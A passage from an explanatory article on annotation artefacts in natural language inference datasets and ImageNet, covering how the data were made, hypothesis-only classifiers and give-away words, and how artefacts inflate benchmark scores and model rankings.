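# Annotation artefacts and overstated benchmark gains: ImageNet and natural language inference

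## What an annotation artefact is, and how ImageNet and the inference datasets were made

An annotation artefact is a pattern that enters a dataset through the way it was written, collected or labelled, and that predicts the right answers without being part of the intended task. Artefacts matter because machine learning researchers compare models by their scores on shared datasets, and a model that picks up an artefact can score well without the ability the dataset is meant to measure. The two best-documented cases are natural language inference (NLI) and ImageNet. NLI is the task of saying whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that was the main measure of progress in computer vision for nearly a decade.

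For both ImageNet and the inference datasets, researchers have asked whether the scores are too high, whether they overstate the improvement from one model to the next, and whether that improvement shows up on other datasets. These questions can have different answers, and much of the confusion about artefacts comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all three.

### Benchmarks, test sets and shortcuts

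A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break it down into a learning problem, a standard dataset with a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Each example in the dataset pairs an input (two sentences, say, or a photograph) with a label, the answer that the dataset's makers recorded for it. Developers fit a model to the training examples and then run it on the test examples, which it has not seen. The usual metric is accuracy. For a model f and n test examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ,

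accuracy(f) = (number of examples for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

The split guards against memorising, since a model that had only stored the training answers would do badly on new examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls it the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make a test score a good estimate of accuracy on further unseen examples: the test data are independent of the model, they are random draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. "Distribution" here means all the examples that the same collecting and labelling process would produce. The estimate therefore applies to new data made in the same way, which would reflect the same habits of the people who made it.

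Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the limit with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes were elsewhere, it did no better than chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules work on the original pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of test pictures of the same kind can show which of these rules a network has learned.

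Real photographs have the same problem. If most cows in a collection stand on grass, detecting grass is a good way to find cows. It also works on a randomly chosen test set, because a random split leaves the artefact in both the training and test data.

Here, a shortcut is a learned rule that exploits an artefact, such as the position of the stars, to give right answers on the benchmark without solving the intended task. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of document images, instead uses "shortcut" for the regularity itself, which is real within its own dataset and useless or misleading on data from any other source. An artefact differs from noise because the regularity is real. Artefacts raise benchmark scores, whereas random mistakes in the labels lower them.

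*Judging by the Cover* (2026), which looks for artefacts in current truthfulness tests for language models, cites a formal definition of an artefact as a feature that predicts the label but has no relevance to the competence under test. Deciding what is relevant takes some judgement. Cows do live on grass, for example, so a grassy background could be considered relevant to recognising them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

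Artefacts had appeared in related tasks before the two main cases came to light. One such task asks a model to pick the right ending for a short story. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reached 72.4 percent on it, against 50 percent for guessing, with a simple classifier that saw only the endings. It did so even though the same worker had written both endings of each pair. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the picture, scored 87 percent.

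### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

In NLI, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Until 2015, human-labelled collections had at most a few thousand training examples. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs, to provide enough data to train neural networks.

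They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the hypotheses. For each task, a worker saw the caption of a photograph, which served as the premise, but not the photograph itself. Most of these captions came from an existing collection named Flickr30k. The worker then wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 people took part, writing an average of about 230 hypotheses each. This method produces the three labels in equal numbers, and nobody has to label the sentences afterwards because workers write each one to fit a label.

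One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock" as the entailment, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" as the neutral hypothesis, and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the contradiction.

All three are good answers, but each label encourages a different kind of sentence. The easiest way to write something certainly true is to leave out detail from the premise, and "at least three people" leaves out who they are and what they are doing. A caption that might be true needs some detail that the premise does not settle, and a writer can always add a motive. To write a false one, a worker can simply add "not". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) use this triple as their illustration in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language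 Inference Data*. They conjectured that the framing of the task shapes how workers write, and called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. They also suspected that the worked example in the instructions influenced workers. Its premise was about two dogs running through a field, and its sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Anyone who reads these before a long session of writing has a template for each label. Gururangan and colleagues, among others, went on to measure how well a classifier can do by relying on such habits without reading the premise.

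To check their labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each pair in about a tenth of the data, including every development and test pair. A label became official if at least three of the five workers chose it, and only about 2 percent of the pairs had no such label. This check can find wrong labels but not artefacts, because a contradiction with "not" in it is still a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues also note that artefacts do not make any particular example incorrect, and that the problem is the mix of examples. Splitting the data into training (550,152 pairs), development (10,000) and test (10,000) sets does not help find artefacts either. Each Flickr30k caption appears in only one set, so a model cannot benefit from having seen a test premise before, but workers wrote the hypotheses in all three sets under the same instructions.

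In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) applied the same method to different source text. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise, one of 387 workers wrote three sentences, one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Five genres appear in the training set, and the other five appear only in the development and test data. There are therefore two test sets, "matched" (genres seen in training) and "mismatched" (new genres).

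The mismatched set is a more demanding test than a random split would be. A rule that relies on the vocabulary of travel guides may well fail on the 9/11 Commission's report. But only the premises come from new sources. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres in response to the same three requests, with small differences in wording, so the same writing habits can appear in both the training genres and the new ones.

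### How search engines and crowd workers labelled ImageNet

In ImageNet, too, the label existed before the example. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took ImageNet's classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For each class, they queried several image search engines with its synonyms. To get more results, they added words from the parent class (for "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one in ten search results was correct at the time, so the team gathered more than 10,000 candidate images per class on average and paid Mechanical Turk workers to remove the wrong ones.

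A worker saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and selected the images that contained an object of that class, whatever else was in the picture. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on the class. A reliable label might take five votes for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat". This design saved money because, as *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) explains, the search query already provides a guess at what the image shows, and checking one guess is cheaper than annotating an image from scratch.

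Most people use "ImageNet" to mean a selection from this larger collection, made for an annual competition that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Since 2012 it has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one label per image. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers normally evaluate on the validation images instead, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) notes. They most often quote top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top prediction matches the recorded label.

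The organisers took the training images from the existing ImageNet and collected the validation images separately, up to three years later, by the same method, so the two sets are not a random split of one collection. The contents of some classes changed in between. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class is mainly canoes in the training set and entirely kayaks in the validation set. But the labelling procedure stayed the same, so both sets carry whatever traces it leaves.

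Those traces arise because the workers never chose between classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) stresses that they did not even know what the other classes were. A photograph of a soldier in a spiked helmet could enter the dataset as "pickelhaube" because that query found it, even though "military uniform" is also a class and the uniform fills more of the picture. Few people can tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier in the dataset, so the workers were likely to accept the wrong breed when a search engine returned it. The class "tiger cat", which should hold striped domestic cats, contains many tigers. Some classes are duplicates in practice. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires, but Kisel and colleagues found that the images in that class show the same thing as those in "sunglasses".

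A search query decided whether a picture was labelled "sunglass" or "sunglasses", and the pictures found with one word may differ from those found with the other in framing, background or the kind of website they come from. With around a thousand training images per class, a model could learn these differences and use them to guess which word the searchers typed. It could then be right on more than half of such pictures, which is the most any model could expect if the labels had been chosen at random. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation images for *Are we done with ImageNet?* because they suspected something of this sort.

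Backgrounds can become artefacts even when every label is correct. People photograph objects in their usual surroundings, and workers had instructions to accept cluttered images, so those surroundings entered the dataset with the objects.

Russakovsky and colleagues tested the procedure by checking 1,500 test images by hand. They found five errors, a precision of 99.7 percent. The recorded labels were therefore highly accurate, but the check did not establish whether another of the 1,000 labels would have been just as correct.

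### Level, gain and ranking

Suppose we test two models, A and B, on a benchmark with an artefact, where they score 80 and 84 percent, and then test both on clean data. The level is a model's accuracy on a test set, and the gain is the difference in accuracy between two models on the same set. In this example the level falls in every case, but the gain need not shrink and the ranking need not change.

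| Test data | Model A | Model B | Gain of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Clean data, both models helped equally by the artefact | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Clean data, B helped somewhat more | 70 | 71 | 1 |
| Clean data, B helped much more | 72 | 70 | −2 |

If the clean scores are 70 and 74, the benchmark overstated both models' scores by ten points but measured the difference between them correctly. If they are 70 and 71, three of the four points of progress came from the artefact. If they are 72 and 70, B is the worse model and the leaderboard ranks the two in the wrong order.

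A little algebra shows what has to happen for each. Write a benchmark score s as a clean score c plus a bonus b from the artefact. Then

s_B − s_A = (c_B − c_A) + (b_B − b_A).

A model's score is too high whenever its bonus is above zero. The gain from A to B is too large only if B's bonus is bigger than A's, and the ranking flips only if B's bonus exceeds A's by more than the whole benchmark gain. In the table, the bonuses for A and B are 10 and 10, then 10 and 13, then 8 and 14. If B's bonus were smaller than A's, the real gain would be larger than the benchmark gain.

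Critics of benchmarks, whose case Hardt summarises, argue that years of competition on one test lead researchers to build models that exploit its artefacts, which is a reason to expect the bonus to grow. But if an artefact is so easy to learn that every model finds it, the bonus is about the same for all of them and new gains must come from somewhere else. We can only tell which is happening by measuring it. Rankings can change, though, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* cites earlier work in which correcting test labels reordered leaderboards.

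The measurement is harder than it looks from the table, because clean data have to be specially prepared. A new test set may contain harder examples, which lower both scores for reasons unrelated to artefacts. It may also be small, which makes the scores less precise. At an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error on 1,000 test examples is about 1.4 points, more than the gap between 70 and 71. On a test set the size of SNLI's, it is just under half a point.

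## Predicting entailment labels without reading the premise

The NLI label of the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" depends on the premise. The hypothesis follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool" and conflicts with "Two women are swimming in the pool", while "Two girls are playing basketball" leaves it open. Tsuchiya (2018) gives this example in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* and reasons that nobody should be able to predict the label without the premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis should then score no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label, which is 34.3 percent on SNLI.

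Three groups tested this independently and published their results in 2018. Each trained a hypothesis-only model, a classifier that is given no premises in training or testing, and each model classified roughly two-thirds of SNLI examples correctly.

### Three classifiers on SNLI and MultiNLI

Tsuchiya's classifier was the simplest. It was a Naive Bayes model, which counts how common each word is among the training hypotheses with each label. For a new hypothesis with words x₁ to xₙ, it picks the label y that makes

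P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y)

as large as possible. Word order plays no part. This was enough for 63.3 percent on the SNLI test set. From the counts that Tsuchiya gives, the model was right on 68 percent of the entailments and 61 percent of both the neutral hypotheses and the contradictions, so all three kinds of sentence contain clues.

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 67.0 percent on SNLI, 53.9 percent on the matched MultiNLI test set and 52.3 percent on the mismatched one. Always guessing the most common label scores about 35 percent on each. Two other types of classifier gave similar results. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment for *HypoNLI*, they came within 0.2 points of all three figures.

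In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) removed the half of InferSent that encodes the premise. InferSent is a neural network that normally encodes both sentences, but this version processed only the words of the hypothesis, in order. Its accuracy was 69.0 percent on SNLI, and 55.5 and 55.2 percent on the matched and mismatched development sets of MultiNLI.

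A neural network that can follow word order was less than six points more accurate on SNLI than a model that only counts words, so most of the signal must be in the workers' choice of words. Accuracy on MultiNLI was nearly the same for genres absent from the training data as for those in it, as one would expect if the clues come from the workers, since the same pool wrote for both.

Guessing alone gets a third of the labels right, so a score of 67 percent does not mean that two-thirds of the hypotheses give their label away. If a classifier knew the label for certain in a share k of the examples and guessed in the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/3. This is 67 percent when k is about one half, and 53.9 percent when k is about 0.31. Real clues vary in strength, so the division into known and guessed is artificial, but k gives a better sense of scale than the raw accuracy does.

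### Ten datasets and three ways of making them

Poliak and colleagues ran their model on ten datasets, which they sorted by how the sentence pairs were created. For SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote the hypotheses. For five others, a program produced or paired the sentences and people only labelled the pairs. The remaining three are automatic conversions of older datasets made for other language tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test sets, except that the majority baselines and model scores for MultiNLI are from the development sets.

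| Construction | Dataset | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only model | Best published result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| | MultiNLI, matched | 425,000 (both sets) | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| | MultiNLI, mismatched | | 35.2 | 55.2 | 83.2 |
| Judged by people | SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| | JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | none |
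| | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 56.3 |
| | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| Converted automatically | SPR | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| | FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its gain was by far the largest on SNLI, followed by MultiNLI and SPR at 20 points or a little more. Tsuchiya suggested that artefacts may come from letting people write the hypotheses, after finding that Naive Bayes gained nothing on SICK, whose sentences were derived from the same photo captions as SNLI's but using hand-made rewriting rules.

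Poliak and colleagues were more cautious and saw no general trend by construction method. Dataset size could also explain their results. The model beat the baseline on the six datasets with 25,000 pairs or more, but not on the four with 10,000 or fewer. On those four it gave every example the most frequent label, which is what a model tends to do when it has too little data to learn anything better. Tsuchiya's comparison has the same weakness. SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs and SICK has 4,500, and the classifier labelled 4,919 of SICK's 4,927 test pairs "neutral". Yet SICK also has artefacts, since Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted its labels. A hypothesis-only model's score is therefore a lower limit on how well the hypotheses predict the labels, because the model may be too weak, or have seen too few examples, to find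 the artefacts.

SPR is the odd result, because a model that ignored the premise beat the best published system, which read both sentences, even though nobody wrote SPR's hypotheses. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) describes how SPR was converted from a set of ratings. Given "The antibody killed the virus", annotators rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing to happen, that it was aware of being involved, and so on for a fixed list of properties. A template turned each question into a statement, such as "The antibody caused the killing to happen", and a rating of 4 or 5 became the label "entailed".

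The record of 80.6 percent was a modest target, since White and colleagues had reported it for a standard network from 2015, as *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) makes clear. The results for single properties explain much of how a model could score 86.6 percent without the premise. Each of the 16 properties has its own usual answer. Things rarely stay stationary during an event, for instance, so "not entailed" is right for that property 96 percent of the time. The template names the property, so a model can learn these usual answers from the hypothesis. The property baselines that Poliak and colleagues list average 74.9 percent on the development set, which is the score a model would get by giving each property its usual answer. Giving the most common answer throughout, the majority baseline, would score 65.3 percent,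 and the hypothesis-only model scored 86.2 percent. Roughly half of that model's gain over the majority baseline could therefore come from knowing which property the template names.

The other half has to come from the noun. The model correctly judged that "Experts" and "Mr. Falls" were sentient and that "The campaign" was not. It failed on words such as "Some" and "Each side", which can't be interpreted without the premise. It judged awareness of the event correctly 88.7 percent of the time, against a baseline of 59.9 percent. Poliak and colleagues considered this a different sort of bias from the one in SNLI, because people really are sentient and campaigns are not.

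DPR tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The premise "The bird ate the pie and it died" comes with two hypotheses, "The bird ate the pie and the bird died" (entailed) and "The bird ate the pie and the pie died" (not entailed). Each hypothesis restates the premise with the pronoun replaced, so a person could easily choose between them without reading the premise. The 2018 model, given only the hypotheses, scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, because it lacked the necessary common sense, such as that pies do not die. A model with that common sense could score far higher on the hypotheses alone, and its score would not be evidence of an artefact.

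### Finding the give-away words

To find out what their classifiers had picked up, the researchers looked for words that occur mostly with one label. Poliak and colleagues used a conditional probability. For a word w and a label l,

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of the hypotheses containing w that have the label l. In a dataset with three equally common labels, a word that is no clue at all has a value near one third for each of them.

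Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when a word w and a label l are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than they would if unrelated. Dividing p(w, l) by p(w) gives p(l | w), so PMI is also log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]. In SNLI p(l) is one third for every label, so PMI and p(l | w) rank words in the same order, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems*.

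Both measures go wrong with rare words. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a p(contradiction | w) of 1 and goes straight to the top of the list. Poliak and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out words with fewer than five occurrences and then sorting the most skewed ones by frequency. Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the counts by adding 100 to each. Gardner and colleagues replaced both remedies with a significance test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of its occurrences have the label in question,

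z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n )

gives the distance between that share and one third in standard errors.

Suppose that one word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, and another in only 10, of which 9 are contradictions. (The counts are invented, and the logarithms are natural.)

| | Frequent word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses containing it | 1,000 | 10 |
| Contradictions among them | 900 | 9 |
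| p(contradiction \| w) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PMI without smoothing | log(0.90 × 3) = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PMI after adding 100 to each count | log(1,000/1,300 × 3) = 0.84 | log(109/310 × 3) = 0.05 |
| z | 38 | 3.8 |

Without smoothing, the two words look equally informative. With it, the frequent word keeps most of its score and the rare one loses nearly all. The significance test also separates them, because the rare word falls short of the threshold. Gardner and colleagues had to set a strict one, a z of about 5, because they tested some 28,000 words at once.

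Even the frequent word adds little accuracy. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word gets 900 of those 1,000 hypotheses right, instead of the 333 it would get by guessing. In a corpus of 550,000 pairs, the extra 567 right answers raise accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. The hypothesis-only models gained around 30 points on SNLI, so they must have used many clues. Gururangan and colleagues noted that even the words that best predicted a label were not very frequent, and inferred from this that workers used many different tricks.

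Some clues are weak but very common. In SNLI, "to" and "for" have the highest z for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment". None would stand out in a list sorted by PMI, because each is only weakly associated with its label, but they appear in many sentences. Other clues span several words. Liu and colleagues collected patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them, and trained a classifier on only the presence of patterns that occur with one label more than half the time. It scored 64.4 percent on SNLI, compared with 60.2 percent using single words only.

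### The writing habits behind the clues

The workers had to write sentences quickly for a small payment, and the lists of words show how they went about it. (The percentages that follow are those of Liu and colleagues for the full SNLI training set, unless another corpus is named.)

For entailments, workers chose more general words, changing "dog" to "animal", "guitar" to "instrument" and "beach" to "outdoors". They replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and men and women with "person" or "human". Of the hypotheses containing "outdoors", 78.8 percent are entailments, as are 74.4 percent of those containing "instrument". Sometimes workers only deleted words. White and colleagues noticed this in 2017, in examples such as "The kid is sliding", taken from a caption about a kid sliding down a tan plastic slide, and attributed it to the incentive to finish quickly. Gururangan and colleagues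 found that in 8.8 percent of SNLI's entailments every word of the hypothesis was already in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses.

For neutral hypotheses, workers added adjectives ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives ("first", "favorite", "most"), and reasons, using "because" and clauses of purpose. The high z of "to" and "for" may well come from those purpose clauses. Workers also made up a story behind the photograph. Hypotheses with "vacation" are neutral 91.0 percent of the time, and those with "winning" 89.9 percent. Some of this looks like a formula that workers reused. Hypotheses with the phrase "A human" are entailments 96.4 percent of the time, and those with "tall human" are neutral 99.7 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues had told workers not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, which they saw happen in a few cases, but a worker could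 follow that rule and still reuse a formula.

Contradictions have the strongest clues. Of the hypotheses containing "Nobody", 99.7 percent are contradictions, as are 95.8 percent of those with "No" as the first word of a sentence. Among the ten most frequent words that were highly skewed towards contradiction, Poliak and colleagues counted four as sweeping negations ("Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty"). Three more were forms of sleeping. Since most of the captions describe somebody doing something, a worker could contradict almost any of them by saying that the person was asleep. In the same way, "naked" contradicts any mention of clothes. "Cats" (93.4 percent) is probably on the list because many of the photographs show dogs, for which a cat is the obvious wrong animal.

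Sentence length is also a clue to the label. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median of 9 words, because workers wrote them by adding information, while 60 percent of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments.

The clues are weaker in MultiNLI, but many are the same. The single words most predictive of entailment go with that label only about 55 percent of the time, although "never" still goes with contradiction 79.0 percent of the time. When they released the corpus, Williams and colleagues had already reported that 48 percent of the development pairs with a negation were contradictions, and 39 percent of those with a comparative or superlative were neutral. Negation also matters more in MultiNLI because it occurs in 31 percent of the pairs, against 5 percent in SNLI. Length is a less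 reliable clue. Sentences of more than 20 words, which are rare, were most often entailments (42 percent), whereas long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral.

Some patterns in SNLI closely match the worked example in its instructions, which is about two dogs in a field. The example's entailment opens with "There", omits the number of dogs, and contains "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words most typical of SNLI's entailments. The neutral caption adds a purpose, catching a stick. The false caption puts the pets on a couch, and "at home" and "in bed" are among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI.

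Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example suggested these habits. This is an inference from the resemblance, since the evidence does not include a second SNLI collected with a different example. MultiNLI's instructions used examples chosen for each genre, and "outdoors" is no longer among its leading entailment words, but its premises also no longer describe photographs, so the comparison is not clean. The example also cannot account for everything. It contains no negation, yet negation is a leading clue to contradiction in both corpora, so workers seem to have used it without prompting.

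Gardner and colleagues put the effect of such habits into a formula for a task with two labels. Suppose that a word would naturally be equally common under both, but that writers reject a share r of the sentences that combine it with label 0. For every sentence with the word and label 1, there are then 1 − r with the word and label 0, so label 1's share of the word's occurrences is

1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r).

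If writers reject half of those sentences, the share is two-thirds. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset. Collecting ten times as many hypotheses from the same people under the same instructions would leave the clue just as strong and make it easier for a model to learn.

### Errors, habits and knowledge of the world

The regularities that these studies found differ in kind, and only a few come from faulty data. The clearest case is FN+, one of the converted datasets. Its makers swapped one word in a sentence for a supposed paraphrase, and bad paraphrases became the "not entailed" examples. Many of these are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", made from "That is the way the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Among those the model labelled correctly, 88 percent of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared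 with 20 percent of the not-entailed ones. Among those it labelled incorrectly, 38 percent of the hypotheses it called entailed were grammatical, compared with 68 percent of those it called not entailed. The model may therefore have learned to some extent to spot ungrammatical sentences, a clue that the conversion introduced and better editing would remove.

SPR is at the other extreme, at least for the nouns. A language system ought to know that experts are sentient, but it is less clear whether that knowledge should earn points on an NLI test. Poliak and colleagues cite Glickman and Dagan's older proposal that a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Almost no premise would then entail "Paris is the capital of France", because it is true anyway. On that view, the model is right about experts, but the example is a poor test of inference.

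Most of the words that give away labels in SNLI are partly a defect of the dataset and partly legitimate evidence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two properties of such a clue. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label it signals. For example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so a reader needs the word to label the pair correctly. But adding "not" doesn't turn every sentence into a contradiction. The word is often necessary but seldom sufficient, and a model goes wrong only if it relies on "not" and ignores the rest.

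The same reasoning covers words that seem more arbitrary. If the premise is about a sleeping dog, replacing "cat" with "dog" in "A cat is asleep" changes the label from contradiction to entailment. When Joshi and colleagues wanted a clue with no bearing on meaning, they had to create one by adding double exclamation marks to MultiNLI hypotheses. The workers' words do bear on the answer, but they are a problem because they let a model guess how the hypothesis relates to a premise it has not seen.

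Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is an artefact, even that between "amazing" and a favourable film review, because a competent reader would never decide on one word alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations differ in kind. If "pizza" and "amazing" both go with favourable reviews, it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine many who use "amazing" as an insult. Using a small artificial grammar, he shows that words are uncorrelated with the label only when several frequencies happen to balance exactly, and he concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

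Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) add in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words across labels would not be enough. In their toy training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can get all four right by memorising the pairs. Balancing ever longer combinations of words would eventually leave nothing to learn. It would also remove useful default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

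The dispute matters less for SNLI and MultiNLI than for film reviews. The task is to judge the relation between two sentences, so success on the hypothesis alone is not evidence that a model can do it, whether the clue comes from a worker's habit or a fact about the world. Eisenstein's objection has more force for repairing the data, because that requires deciding which regularities to remove.

Deleting examples that contain artefacts is a poor remedy, since the examples themselves are sound. One SNLI premise reads "Two cats playing on the bed together", with the hypothesis "The dogs are playing on the bed". Liu and colleagues found two patterns in this hypothesis that each occur with the label contradiction more than 80 percent of the time, but a careful reader of both sentences would still choose that label. Gururangan and colleagues, who used their classifier to sort the test examples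 into easy and hard ones, warned that removing the easy ones can create new artefacts. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign that the label is something else. A model would also lose examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

They suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead. The invented word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are entailments and 50 are neutral. Balancing it would mean keeping all 1,000 and having people write another 850 entailments and 850 neutral hypotheses that contain the word.

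## What a hypothesis-only score says about a model that reads both sentences

When a hypothesis-only model gets 67 percent of SNLI right, its score shows that SNLI's hypotheses contain clues to the label. It doesn't show whether a full model, one trained on premises and hypotheses together, uses those clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A person who sees the premises may still learn to do the task properly, even though someone without them has to cheat.

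Researchers have studied full models by looking at which examples they get wrong, retraining them on data with fewer clues, and changing the premise to see whether the answer changes.

### Easy and Hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues used their fastText classifier to divide each test set in two. They called the examples it labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone "Easy" and the rest "Hard". They then trained three of the best neural networks of the time (DAM, ESIM and DIIN) on both sentences of the ordinary training data and tested them on each part. The table gives accuracy in percent.

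| Test set | Part | DAM | ESIM | DIIN | Gain from DAM to DIIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Full | 84.7 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 1.8 |
| | Easy | 92.4 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 1.0 |
| | Hard | 69.4 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 3.3 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Full | 72.0 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 5.0 |
| | Easy | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 2.3 |
| | Hard | 55.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 8.3 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Full | 72.1 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 4.4 |
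| | Easy | 85.7 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 1.1 |
| | Hard | 56.2 | 58.9 | 64.4 | 8.2 |

All three models did far worse on the Hard examples than on the Easy ones. DAM's accuracy was 23 points lower in SNLI and 29.5 points lower in both MultiNLI test sets. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts and were worse at inference than people had believed.

The full score is an average of the two parts, weighted by their size. Since fastText was right on 67 percent of the SNLI test set, DAM's score should be

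0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 84.8,

which is the reported 84.7 give or take rounding.

The 69.4 is not DAM's score on clean data, because the Hard part consists entirely of examples that a hypothesis-only model got wrong. The clues in those examples tend to point to the wrong label. If the hypotheses contained no clues, a hypothesis-only model would still be right a third of the time by luck. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, ran their own hypothesis-only network on SNLI's Hard examples, and it scored 25.6 percent, which is worse than guessing.

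A rough correction is to reweight the parts so that Easy examples make up one-third of the test set, as they would if hypotheses carried no information. DAM's score on SNLI is then

1/3 × 92.4 + 2/3 × 69.4 = 77.1,

or 7.6 points below the benchmark figure. On MultiNLI, the same correction takes DAM from 72.0 to 65.6 (matched) and from 72.1 to 66.0 (mismatched). These are only estimates, since they assume that accuracy within each part would stay the same.

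### Gains on the Hard examples

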